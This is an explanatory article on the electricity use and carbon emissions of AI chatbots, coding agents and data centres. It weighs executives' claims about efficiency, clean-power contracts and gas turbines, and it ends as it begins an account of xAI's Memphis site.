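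His arithmetic is probably right on the narrower version too. The human body uses about 100 watts, so spending ten minutes on a question takes about 16 Wh, or 3 Wh for the brain alone. The chatbot uses 0.34 Wh. Bahi's figure for an answer from a reasoning model is 4.7 Wh, still well below the whole body's 16 Wh.

The comparison cannot show that AI saves energy. A person eats the same dinner whether or not they answer the question, so a chatbot's electricity use is added to the energy used to produce the food. It would replace that energy only if there were fewer people. Altman did not propose this, but the implication helps explain why his remark was so badly received. SiliconANGLE quotes Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, who objected that Altman was "ignoring the value of humanity itself". Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, also rejected the comparison.

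The 100 billion ancestors don't support his argument either. AI models learn from text that people wrote, so if evolution and the whole of human culture count as part of training a person, they also count as part of training ChatGPT. The comparison also leaves out emissions, which determine the climate damage. Growing food emits more greenhouse gas per kilowatt-hour than most power grids, but those emissions existed before AI, and new data centres add more.

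### From a chat answer to an agent's working day

Both companies' figures describe short exchanges from 2025. Since then people have begun to use AI in ways that need far more computing. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer, and agents need even more. An agent fixing a bug, for example, calls a model dozens or hundreds of times as it reads files, runs tests and tries again, sometimes for hours.

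Bahi's reference values rise steeply along this path. His paper includes a rule for scaling them up. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| What each person does in a day | Energy per person (Wh) | Average power for a billion people (GW) | Electricity in a year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short chat answers | 3.4 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
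| Ten reasoning answers | 47 | 2 | 17 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 6 | 55 |
| A full day of work with coding agents | 2,150 | 90 | 785 |

All the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The first row is less than 0.3% of that total, and the last row is more than one and a half times the total. The last row is an upper extreme, because a billion people will not spend their days directing coding agents any time soon, but the range is still too wide for a single statement about "AI's footprint per person" to cover both.

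In the table, a developer who works with coding agents all day uses about 2.15 kWh of electricity at the data centre, nearly as much as the 2.3 kWh of energy in the food they eat. Generating that electricity on a US grid emits about 0.8 kilograms of CO2 a day, or under 200 kilograms over a working year. This is still a small part of one person's emissions, but no longer a negligible one.

The figures for agents are much less certain than those for chat. Almost nobody has put a meter on the servers that run commercial agents, so Bahi relies on a few analysts who multiplied their own token counts by an assumed energy per token. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one.)

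*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain this is. It draws on a log of one engineer's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 9 June to 18 August 2026. The engineer's 752 tasks consumed nearly a billion tokens, about 95% of which the model had already processed. At each step, an agent rereads the whole conversation so far, including the code it has read and the results of earlier steps. To save work, the system stores its partial calculations on that text. Reading them back takes less computation than processing the text again, but it still uses energy, and the engineer's agent read about 260 stored tokens for every new one it wrote.

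The researchers estimated the energy used over the ten weeks in two ways. EcoLogits, an existing calculator that counts only the text the model writes, not the text it reads, gave about 10 kWh. Their own method, which counts stored text at a reduced rate, gave about 250 kWh. That is 13 Wh or 330 Wh per task, and Bahi's figure of 150 Wh lies in between.

Neither estimate has much evidence behind it. The team had tested its model only on short requests, while those in the log were about a hundred times longer, and reading stored text accounts for most of its estimate. Changing each assumption in turn did not close the gap between the two estimates. The EcoLogits estimate must still be too low, because reading stored text uses some energy. The team's most practical finding is that starting each task in a fresh conversation would have cut its estimate by about 60%, because most of the text the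 agent reread came from earlier tasks.

Researchers can measure smaller agents directly by running them on their own machines. *AgentStop* (2026) tested an open model as a coding agent on consumer hardware. The longest tasks took as many as 50 to 60 calls and ten minutes, though many runs ended within 20 to 30 steps. Each failed coding task wasted about 3 Wh, and each failed attempt to answer a question from the web wasted about 0.35 Wh. So working through many calls does not by itself require 150 Wh. Much depends on the size of the model and how much text it rereads.

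More elaborate agents generally use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several set-ups for software tasks on different hardware. The simplest used the least energy in 11 of 15 pairings, and a team of several agents never did. Wrong answers also waste energy. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), one mid-sized model finished every task but got only 76% of them right, so it used about a third more energy per correct result than per finished task.

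### Small answers and a large total

Short questions do not explain the size of the largest data centres. Project Marvel, a data centre planned for Bessemer, Alabama, would draw 1,200 megawatts at full demand, according to Inside Climate News' *20 Years After ‘An Inconvenient Truth,’ Al Gore Grapples*. At that rate it would use about 10.5 TWh a year, more than eight times the electricity needed to give a billion people ten short answers a day.

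A study in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 estimated that the 400 largest US data centres cause about 28.3 million tons of CO2 a year through their electricity use, more than Denmark emits (PBS News' *400 largest U.S. data centers produced more carbon dioxide in a year* (2026)). Short chat answers would cause that much only if every person on Earth requested about 70 a day. The emissions come mostly from the other things data centres do, such as ordinary cloud services, video, search, training, reasoning and agents. The study counts all these uses together, so it doesn't show how much is due to AI.

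Altman's figure and the campaigners' totals can therefore both be correct, and neither is evidence against the other. Telling people to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe is poor climate advice, but the fact that the recipe uses only a third of a watt-hour doesn't show that data centres are harmless.

The total also depends on how companies build AI into products people already use. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, collected 90 examples of AI features that companies had added to 53 existing apps and programs. WhatsApp's search bar now also leads to Meta's AI assistant, and Snapchat pins its assistant above users' conversations and doesn't let them remove it. The researchers drew the sample from their own examples and those of their friends and followers, and they did not measure energy. Still, the examples are a good reason to doubt that demand for AI simply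 reflects what users want.

### What companies do not have to publish

Researchers' main objection to the per-query figures is that companies choose which ones to publish. Google chose a median, which does not reflect how much energy the heaviest requests use. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 95 short answers use 0.3 Wh each, four reasoning answers use 5 Wh each, and one agent task uses 150 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh and the average is about 2 Wh. The agent task accounts for about three-quarters of the energy, and its energy use could grow tenfold without changing the median.

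Altman's average in principle includes heavy use, but he didn't explain what counts as a query. He also published it before OpenAI released GPT-5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh for a long, reasoning-heavy GPT-5 request, 100 times Altman's figure. OpenAI has the data to confirm or correct that estimate.

None of the per-task estimates in Bahi's database includes the energy used to make the chips, which could matter. Microsoft's emissions from equipment and buildings in 2025 were about three-quarters of its location-based emissions from electricity. That ratio overstates the effect for a single answer, because a fast-growing company buys equipment it will use for years, but the omission still matters. Training probably matters little for popular models. Even the assumed 350,000 MWh, spread over a year of ten answers a day for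 a billion people, would add only 0.1 Wh to each answer.

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025 and found that direct disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, when developers of 10% of that year's models reported something. By early 2025, the developers of most new models published nothing that would allow even an estimate. In May 2025, 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many different models, went to models with no such information. Altman and Google have since released figures that improved disclosure somewhat, but outsiders can't check them.

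Companies have a plausible reason for secrecy, since competitors could use the energy per answer to infer something about a model's size and design. That reason is weaker for a company-wide AI total, which would reveal very little about any one model. Secrecy has also hurt the companies, because without an official number the press adopted an estimate that was about ten times too high.

Laws could require better disclosure. Better figures would also help utilities decide how many power plants to build. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins on earlier claims about electricity demand that were badly wrong and led to hundreds of unneeded plants. It also cites the journalist Debra Kahn's point that data centres have so far raised total US electricity demand by only a tiny amount. At present the public mostly relies on what companies say about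 themselves, which *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) compares with research on their actual impact. Better disclosure might well show that Altman is right about chat. It would be much more informative about agents, where the best available estimates for the same ten weeks of work differ by a factor of 25.

### Gore and the landfills

Gore, who has spent decades campaigning on climate change, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that data-centre emissions were a "cause for concern but not panic". He said all AI data centres together emit "only a fraction of the emissions from uncovered landfills in the world". He made the remarks as Generation Investment Management, the firm he co-founded, published its yearly report on sustainability trends. The newspaper noted that Generation holds shares in Microsoft and has invested in clean data centres in Brazil and in several software companies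 that use or serve AI.

His comparison is correct. Joshi (2026), who reproduced the article in a critical thread on social media, puts the methane from all landfills at up to a billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. The IEA estimates that electricity for all data centres, not only those for AI, produces 180 million tonnes, a little under a fifth of that upper figure.

But a fraction of landfill emissions can still be a lot. Joshi points out that landfills emit more than the power grid of any country except China, the United States and India. He adds that many worthwhile climate measures would save less than fixing landfills, and nobody concludes that those measures are pointless. By the same logic, he writes, one could dismiss landfills because electric cars would save more. A tonne-for-tonne comparison also understates how long the data centres' effect will last, because landfill methane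 breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the CO2 from a gas turbine stays in the air for centuries.

The comparison also uses present emissions, and data centres are growing much faster than landfills. The IEA's central projection for their emissions in 2035 rose from about 300 million tonnes in its 2025 report to 350 million in its April 2026 update, about a third of Joshi's landfill figure. Joshi writes that if developers built all the gas power now planned for data centres, it would emit as much as the whole British economy. They probably won't, since companies announce more projects than they finish. Even so, Feldscher (2026) reports for Harvard's school of public health, in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, that the AI data centres under construction in the United States could cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the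 coming years.

Gore's other comparison, with air conditioning, has similar limits. Begeek's *L'essor des data centers pour l'IA relance le débat sur l'énergie* (2026) reports his point that air conditioning already uses more electricity than the whole European Union and that demand may triple by 2050. This puts data centres' electricity use in proportion, but it also means that grids in hot countries will have to supply both at once.

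In an interview with Inside Climate News in May 2026, he called data centres "a real problem" nationally and globally, and said he sided with the residents of Bessemer who oppose Project Marvel. That site alone could raise demand on Alabama Power's system by up to 10%, so a load that is small worldwide can be large for the utility that supplies it. He doubted that anyone could hold back the AI revolution, and preferred giving developers incentives to build renewables beside their data centres over banning new centres.

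According to Begeek, the hyperscalers' new gas turbines bother him most, because a gas plant built today locks in decades of fossil fuel use. He favours solar, wind and batteries, which he thinks increasingly make sense on cost as well. His reassurance therefore depends on which power plants the companies build next, and he objects to data centres that run on their own gas turbines.

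## The argument that efficiency and clean power will catch up

Gore's reassurance depends on companies choosing clean power plants from now on. Many executives concede that AI's own emissions are rising but expect investment in clean power or better technology to bring them down. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, points to chips that do more work per watt. Google says its demand for electricity funds new clean power. Sam Altman has looked to a breakthrough that would make energy abundant.

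### More work per watt

Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. He resigned in November 2026 after reports about his private life raised national security questions, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. He gave his title as chief executive in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), delivered to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

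At Nvidia's GTC conference on 16 March 2026, Huang said that one generation of chips had raised performance per watt 35-fold, and that an outside analyst had accused him of understating a 50-fold gain. He estimated that the traditional improvement in transistors would have raised it about 1.5-fold (NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026)). NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives the 50-fold figure for a single model, DeepSeek-R1, so other work may gain less. It also reports that output per megawatt has risen a million-fold over six generations of chips.

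Huang argued that better chips let a data centre produce more tokens from the same power, but he did not say that data centres would use less. "A one gigawatt factory will never become two," he said. Since the power is fixed, the owner wants as many tokens as possible to sell from each watt. Nvidia's newest system can run on cooling water at 45°C, which Huang said makes the energy once spent on cooling available to the computers.

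Better chips would cut electricity use if owners retired the old ones and stopped adding sites. Huang said cloud prices for Ampere, a chip Nvidia first shipped about six years ago, are rising, so many customers still want the older, less efficient hardware. Microsoft alone added 31 data centres in one quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global.

Huang also said that demand for computing had risen a million-fold in two years, multiplying a 10,000-fold rise in the computing that AI work requires by a 100-fold rise in usage. The computing actually run cannot have risen that much. Even with a 50-fold gain in efficiency, electricity use would have risen 20,000-fold, whereas the IEA estimated that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Huang called his figure "the feeling that we all have". It is still informative, because he is the person best placed to boast about efficiency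 and he expects demand to grow faster than efficiency does.

### How efficiency can raise the total

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power would lead factories to install more engines. This is an extreme case of the rebound effect, because the extra use is larger than the saving.

Suppose a data centre does 100 tasks that each use one unit of energy, and new chips then halve the energy per task. The table shows what happens if the lower cost leads people to ask for more tasks.

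| Tasks after the change | Energy per task | Total energy | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0% |
| 150 | 0.5 | 75 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 100% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 300% |

If each task uses half as much energy but use doubles, the saving disappears. If use grows fourfold, total energy doubles. Google's recent history resembles the fourfold case on a larger scale. It reports about six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, yet its electricity use has grown by 250% since 2019, according to Trellis. Its computing must have grown roughly twentyfold.

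Growth in computing counts as rebound only if cheaper computing caused it. If people would have wanted 400 tasks anyway, the old chips would have used 400 units, and the new ones saved half of that. Nobody can observe how many tasks people would have wanted without the new chips, and most disputes about efficiency in AI are about that number.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly took the view that use responds strongly to cost. On 27 January 2025, investors were selling technology shares because the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading chatbot for a fraction of what its American rivals spent. Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket" (Fortune (2025)). Microsoft was due to report quarterly results two days later, and analysts expected questions about whether it still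 needed to spend so much on AI. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) describes the post as a happy spin on the news.

For Microsoft's shareholders, a large rebound means that the new data centres will have customers. But a company that expects a large rebound cannot also expect efficiency to shrink its footprint. Nadella didn't mention electricity and has not claimed that efficiency will reduce Microsoft's total use, though his forecast is evidence against that claim.

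Efficiency has kept up with demand before. In the 2010s several studies found that data centres' electricity use was levelling off while their workload kept growing, as Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Plateau That Never Comes*. Companies were moving work from half-idle machines in small server rooms to large, well-run sites, and cutting the power used for cooling and other overheads.

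Much of that gain is available only once. Engineers measure overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a perfect score is 1. Microsoft's data centres averaged 1.17 in 2025. Removing all the remaining overhead would cut their electricity use by about 15%, but Microsoft's electricity use grew by 24% that year.

### Five tests for an efficiency claim

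Gujral and colleagues, computer and information scientists in Toronto and Edinburgh, accept that the efficiency gains are real. They object to companies and researchers who treat a gain in one part of the system as evidence about the whole, and propose five tests for distinguishing partial gains from system-wide ones. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Test | What it asks | Example of a weak claim |
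|---|---|---|
| Metric | Is the claim about totals, or about amounts per unit? | Google cites computing per unit of electricity, while its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 |
| Boundary | What does the claim count? | Amazon's cloud business highlights better cooling and lower-carbon concrete |
| Reinvestment | What happens to the savings? | Cheaper training may simply lead to more models and more use |
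| Burden shifting | Did the harm fall, or did it move? | Microsoft's Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell while its total rose |
| Governance | What obliges anyone to keep the total down? | The IEA models slower growth in demand, with no rule that would bring it about |

A claim that fails the tests of metric, boundary and reinvestment can still be true as a claim about efficiency. If it also fails the other two tests, and the speaker presents the system as sustainable, Gujral and colleagues say that it "begins to function as greenwashing". They are describing the claim's effect on its audience and don't infer a motive. The Microsoft example is now out of date, because the company's Scope 2 figure jumped once it stopped counting cheap certificates.

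The most useful test here is whether efficiency savings are reinvested in more computing. In 2022 Google researchers predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI models would plateau and then shrink if developers adopted best practices, such as more efficient models and chips, and data centres on cleaner grids. Gujral and colleagues point out that even if this prediction is right about training, the work can move to fine-tuning, generating synthetic training data and, above all, answering users. Adding AI answers to a search engine by default also increases the energy used by an ordinary search, however efficient each answer is.

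They also found that none of the five companies whose reports they checked (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre operator Equinix) promises that its total electricity use will level off, only that its growth will be cleaner. By the companies' own account, then, efficiency will not catch up with that growth, and the argument depends mostly on clean power.

Two of the paper's positions are too strong. Its governance test requires binding limits on expansion, so a company whose emissions fell for ten years through voluntary purchases would still fail. Gujral and colleagues also write that existing research "thoroughly debunks" the idea of cutting absolute emissions while infrastructure keeps growing, but the three studies they cite are mainly about whole economies. A data centre is a simpler case because its largest source of emissions is electricity, which engineers know how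 to generate without carbon. The open question is whether companies will build that clean power fast enough.

### Emissions that would have happened

Brandt writes that Google avoided more than 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 through better hardware, better software and clean-energy purchases. She says the company's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large, and that this "proves our decarbonization tools are working".

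The arithmetic holds, since 58 million tonnes is about four times Google's ambition-based footprint of 14 or 15 million, but it compares Google with a hypothetical version of itself that emits five times as much. Clean-power purchases account for about 12 million tonnes of the difference, the gap between Google's location-based and market-based Scope 2 emissions. That leaves roughly 46 million for efficiency. If all of it came from generating electricity, at the average emissions of the grids Google uses, it would correspond to about 130 TWh a year. Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, so the hypothetical Google would have used around 170 TWh, more than a third of what all the world's data centres consumed.

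Some of the 46 million tonnes belongs to the supply chain, so the real assumption is less extreme, but it is still very hard to believe. If each answer had used several times as much power, many AI products would have cost too much to offer and utilities could not have connected the load, so Google would have been smaller.

The table of tasks shows the same problem. An owner who halves the energy per task but does four times as many tasks uses 200 units, up from 100. She can truthfully say she avoided using another 200, because 400 tasks on the old chips would have used 400 units. The avoided amount also grows with the business. If Google doubled in size with the same technology, it could report 116 million tonnes avoided while emitting twice as much.

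Microsoft's dotted line ends at 34 million tonnes and its reported total is 20 million, which implies a footprint only 1.7 times as large without its measures. Google has not achieved three times as much as Microsoft, whose list of measures leaves out more efficient servers. If Google counted only its clean-power purchases, its footprint without them would have been a little under twice as large, close to Microsoft's result.

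These baselines are good evidence that a company emits less per unit of computing than it used to. They also show that its contracts matter, to the extent that they brought new plants onto the grid. They cannot prove that its total emissions are lower than they would otherwise have been, because that depends on how much it would have built with worse technology.

### Signed contracts and running plants

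Google contracted for 12 gigawatts of new clean power in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Most of its portfolio is solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time. At a typical average of a little over a quarter of full power, 12 gigawatts would generate about 28 TWh a year. Google's data centres used about 12 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, so one year's contracts, once built, would generate more than twice that year's growth in demand. This is the best single figure for the claim that clean power can catch up.

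However, the plants come later than the demand. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that the carbon-free share of the electricity Google's data centres use, matched hour by hour, slipped from 66% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. Total electricity use grew by 38%, so the electricity that was not carbon-free rose from about 10 TWh to nearly 15 TWh, an increase of more than 40%. Market-based accounting doesn't show this growth. By that method, Google's emissions from electricity fell by 3%, after falling by 12% the year before (Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026)).

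Google now has nearly 35 gigawatts under contract. If all of it were running, it would generate about 80 TWh a year, roughly twice what its data centres use, so much of it is probably not running yet. Only half of Microsoft's 40 gigawatts is online. Until the rest arrives, the new data centres draw on the grid's existing plants or on gas plants built in the meantime.

Solar and wind also don't supply power at all hours, so both companies have signed contracts for sources that can. S&P Global gives the planned dates for several of them.

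| Project | Buyer | Capacity (MW) | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion fusion plant, Washington state | Microsoft | 50 | 2028 |
| Ormat geothermal plants, Nevada | Google | 150 | 2028–2030 |
| Duane Arnold, restart of a closed reactor, Iowa | Google | 615 | 2029 |
| Kairos small modular reactors, Tennessee | Google | 500 | 2030–2035 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems plant, Virginia | Google | 200 | Early 2030s |

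The advanced reactors and the two fusion plants add up to 750 megawatts. Running nearly all the time, they would generate about 6 TWh a year, half of the increase in electricity use at Google's data centres in 2025. Most of that power would arrive after 2030, when Google and Microsoft have promised to meet their climate goals. Helion has begun construction, but fusion has never powered a grid commercially, so there is reason to doubt that it will deliver power in two years. S&P Global treats Microsoft's Helion contract as a small bet with limited downside.

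None of these contracts can therefore contribute much to the 2030 targets, though the restarted reactor can contribute more than the new designs. If clean power catches up this decade, it will be through solar panels, batteries and wind turbines that developers can already order.

### What large buyers have speeded up

A developer can borrow against a twenty-year contract with a company as rich as Google. S&P Global credits Google with helping to finance dozens of projects this way. Long-term purchase agreements make up 90% of the portfolio S&P tracks. The four hyperscalers have together contracted around 140 gigawatts of clean capacity, and Google holds about a quarter of it.

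Other customers might have signed for some of those solar farms. The evidence is stronger where no ordinary customer was waiting:

- In 2021 Google agreed to finance a pilot plant by Fervo Energy, a company developing a new kind of geothermal power. The pilot began running in Nevada in 2023. Google then proposed a special tariff under which the local utility would buy 115 megawatts from a larger Fervo plant and resell it to Google, and the state's regulators approved it in 2025.
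- Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for 835 megawatts from the reactor at Three Mile Island that is to reopen as the Crane Clean Energy Center. S&P Global calls it the first hyperscaler to fund the restart of a closed nuclear plant instead of buying power from a working one.

In both cases the buyer took a risk that utilities had not. The Fervo deals could matter well beyond Google, because once a technology gets through its expensive early plants, it becomes available to everyone, as subsidised solar panels did.

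Other contracts add less new power to the grid. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Hawks Nest, a hydroelectric plant in West Virginia that is nearly 100 years old. The owner is modernising it, but only the extra output from that work will be new, because other customers were already using the rest.

Even under a perfect contract, a solar farm that supplies a new data centre only prevents an increase in emissions. It doesn't close a coal plant, and the world's climate goals require closing a great many. The hyperscalers help clean up the grid faster only if they add more clean power than they consume, or make clean power cheaper for others. Google's 2025 contracts might add that much once the projects are built, if the company's demand stops growing so fast.

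S&P Global thinks the companies will keep buying clean power because it also makes business sense. Renewables are quick to build, and long contracts protect buyers from swings in fuel prices. These are more durable reasons to buy than a climate pledge. But companies that choose solar for its speed may choose another source when that is quicker to build.

### Energy without limit

Altman went further than his colleagues on 16 January 2024, at a Bloomberg event during the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that AI would use vastly more power than people expected, and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough" (Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024)). According to Sloan's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (2024), he said the breakthrough could be fusion, or "radically cheaper" solar power with storage.

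Sam Altman has invested in several of the companies developing clean power. He put $375 million into Helion in 2021, according to Reuters, and has also invested in Oklo, a nuclear start-up. In 2024 he and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the investors who put $20 million into Exowatt, which stores solar energy as heat. Exowatt hopes to sell power for one cent per kilowatt-hour; American industry was paying about eight cents at the time. Raul Martynek, who runs the data-centre company DataBank, told Sloan that the $20 million was "a pittance" and that he expected no real impact for three to five years.

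Altman's statement sounds as if AI would stop growing without the breakthrough. Almost three years later, fusion still powers no data centre, but AI has grown enormously on existing grids and existing kinds of power plant. The companies needed a breakthrough only to grow this fast without raising emissions. One of the technologies he suggested has partly arrived without any single breakthrough, as solar panels and batteries have kept getting cheaper and now make up most new power capacity in the United States.

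In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, treats rising energy use as the foundation of a good life rather than a problem to solve. He wants everyone to reach the American level of energy consumption, and then for that level to rise a thousandfold, with nuclear fission and later fusion supplying the energy without emissions. He lists "sustainability" among the ideas that have held technology back. He does not argue that environmental harm is worth accepting, because he believes that richer and more advanced societies improve their environment.

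His case has some force for the billions of people who use very little energy and would gain refrigeration, clean cooking and hospitals with reliable power if they had more. It is a much weaker defence of today's emissions, because the abundant clean energy he describes does not exist yet. Taken literally, his thousandfold increase could also warm the planet directly. People use energy at an average rate of about 19 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. A thousand times as much, spread over the Earth's surface, would add about 37 watts per square metre, roughly ten times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar panels mostly redirect heat that sunlight would have delivered anyway, but reactors release new heat even if they emit little carbon.

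Huang makes a more modest version of the abundance argument. "This is going to happen for sure, energy cost is going to drop," he told a conference in Houston on 3 February 2026, because the market is forcing companies to invest in supply (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026)). Prices could fall if supply grows faster than demand. But this market pressure doesn't favour clean supply, and cheaper energy would encourage people to use more.

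In July 2025, Bryony Worthington asked Josh Parker, Nvidia's head of sustainability, on the podcast Cleaning Up (2025) whether rising demand brings clean innovation sooner or just means burning more coal and gas. Parker called himself a "very sincere optimist" about the medium term, reasoning that AI would probably become the best tool for sustainability the world has ever seen. This repeats the repayment argument and doesn't settle which power plants will supply the chips.

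Elon Musk proposes putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can work almost without interruption. He gave this as one of the main reasons for merging his rocket company, SpaceX, with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and the merged business could sell both the launches and the computing. Google has explored the idea too. That month Altman, a rival of Musk's, told The Indian Express that the idea was "ridiculous" for now (SiliconANGLE). He said that launching the equipment costs far too much compared with buying power on Earth, and that broken chips would be hard to repair in orbit. He thought that space might suit some uses one day, but that orbital data centres would not matter at scale this decade. If he is right, they will come too late to help meet any of the 2030 targets.

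## The argument that there is no time to wait, and the turn to gas

Fusion reactors and orbiting solar panels are years away, and AI companies want electricity now. Many of their leaders argue that whoever waits for clean power will lose to a rival company or to China, so they must build whatever can start soonest. In the United States, that increasingly means gas turbines beside the data centre. Executives who argue this way usually admit to burning gas and accept it as necessary for speed. Whether it is necessary depends on how close the race is and whether a cleaner source could start as soon.

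### The wait for the grid

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) makes this case in the most detail. The company expects the US AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and a single training run to need a 5-gigawatt data centre by then. A developer can build a very large data centre in 18 to 24 months. But getting permission to connect a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and new transmission lines since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average. The US added 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

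Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a similar complaint in a letter to the White House on 27 October. He wrote of an "electron gap" with China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. He also wanted quicker reviews under the Clean Air Act, with uniform rules for data centres' backup generators and a fast track for projects that matter to the grid's reliability. He listed "natural gas and solar projects behind the meter" among the things OpenAI was already building.

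Anthropic warns in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that without enough power at home, American developers may have to move operations overseas, which could expose sensitive technology to adversaries.

Both companies would save time and money if the government granted these requests. But the queue is real, and Google also blames slow grid connections for its trouble getting carbon-free power.

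### What executives have said about their gas plants

In September 2025, Altman showed visitors round OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas. The site will need about 900 megawatts and is the first data centre of Stargate, the $500 billion building programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. "We're burning gas to run this data center," Altman said, according to Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*. He added that Stargate hoped to rely on many other sources in the long run.

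Company officials described the same gas plant as backup power, according to *OpenAI, Oracle Show Off First Stargate Data Center in Texas*. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that Crusoe, the developer, has said the site draws mainly on the Texas grid and its growing supply of renewable energy. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because a turbine that runs all year emits far more than one that runs for a few days.

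Microsoft is developing at least two data centres that will rely on gas, in Texas and West Virginia. When Axios asked Nakagawa about them in July 2026, she said the company balances its climate goals with reliability and the need to bring power online quickly. She pointed to the several gigawatts of carbon-free electricity Microsoft already has in Texas. A spokesperson said the company was exploring ways of "mitigating the emissions associated with these plants", but named none. Nakagawa didn't say the emissions were acceptable, but balancing climate goals against speed implies that speed can sometimes take priority.

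Some of the new gas power reaches data centres through a utility. In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three gas plants, about 2.3 gigawatts in all, which the utility Entergy is building largely to supply a Meta data centre.

### Why turbines come first

Most large modern gas plants are combined-cycle plants. A gas turbine drives one generator, and its hot exhaust boils water to make steam that drives a second, so the plant gets much more electricity from the same fuel than the gas turbine could produce alone. Developers in a hurry can rarely get one, because the wait for the turbines has grown to as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

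Crusoe bought aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate electricity. They are small and leave the factory largely assembled, and a site with its own turbines doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Crusoe applied for a Texas permit to build a 360-megawatt plant at Abilene five months before the Stargate announcement, and the state approved it in six days. The company ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and 19 more the following June, which together can generate more than a gigawatt.

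The gas turbines that are quickest to install have no steam stage, so they waste more heat and typically emit around 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.35 for a good combined-cycle plant. Gas isn't always quick. Anthropic notes that a gas plant can take two years or more to build even after its owner has every permit. Cleanview found Stargate's data centres slower and more expensive than competitors' sites.

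### How long a temporary plant lasts

A 1-gigawatt gas plant that runs at 80% of capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour would generate about 7 million megawatt-hours and emit about 2.8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Over 25 years it would emit about 70 million tonnes, or roughly 40% of the IEA's estimate of one year's emissions from electricity for all the world's data centres.

| How the owner uses the 1-gigawatt plant | CO2 over 25 years (million tonnes) |
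|---|---|
| 80% of capacity throughout | 70 |
| The same, with less efficient turbines (0.5 tonnes per MWh) | 88 |
| The same as the first row, capturing 90% of the CO2 | 7 |
| 80% for five years, then 10% as backup | 21 |
| 80% for five years, then none | 14 |
| Backup only, 100 hours a year | 1 |

The last three rows leave out emissions from whatever else supplies the data centre. Even so, the table shows that a company would avoid a lot of emissions by keeping its promise to use gas only as a bridge. But the company has reasons to keep using gas. By year five it has paid for the turbines and the pipeline, so a new solar farm has to cost less than the fuel alone. The data centre will also still need power, and the grid connection may be late.

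The industry can reasonably reply that a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour is hardly worse than the average American grid today, at about 0.37, and that extra demand on the grid often makes existing gas and coal plants run harder anyway. But if the grid's figure fell steadily to 0.1 over 25 years, the same data centre would cause about 41 million tonnes of emissions on grid power and 70 million on its own gas, because its turbines would not get cleaner with age.

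### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Musk's xAI has prioritised speed more than most companies. In June 2024 the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city, and gas turbines began to arrive soon afterwards. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* is a dated account of what followed. The centre's lawyers represent xAI's opponents, and the tone reflects this, but most of the entries are public filings and permits.

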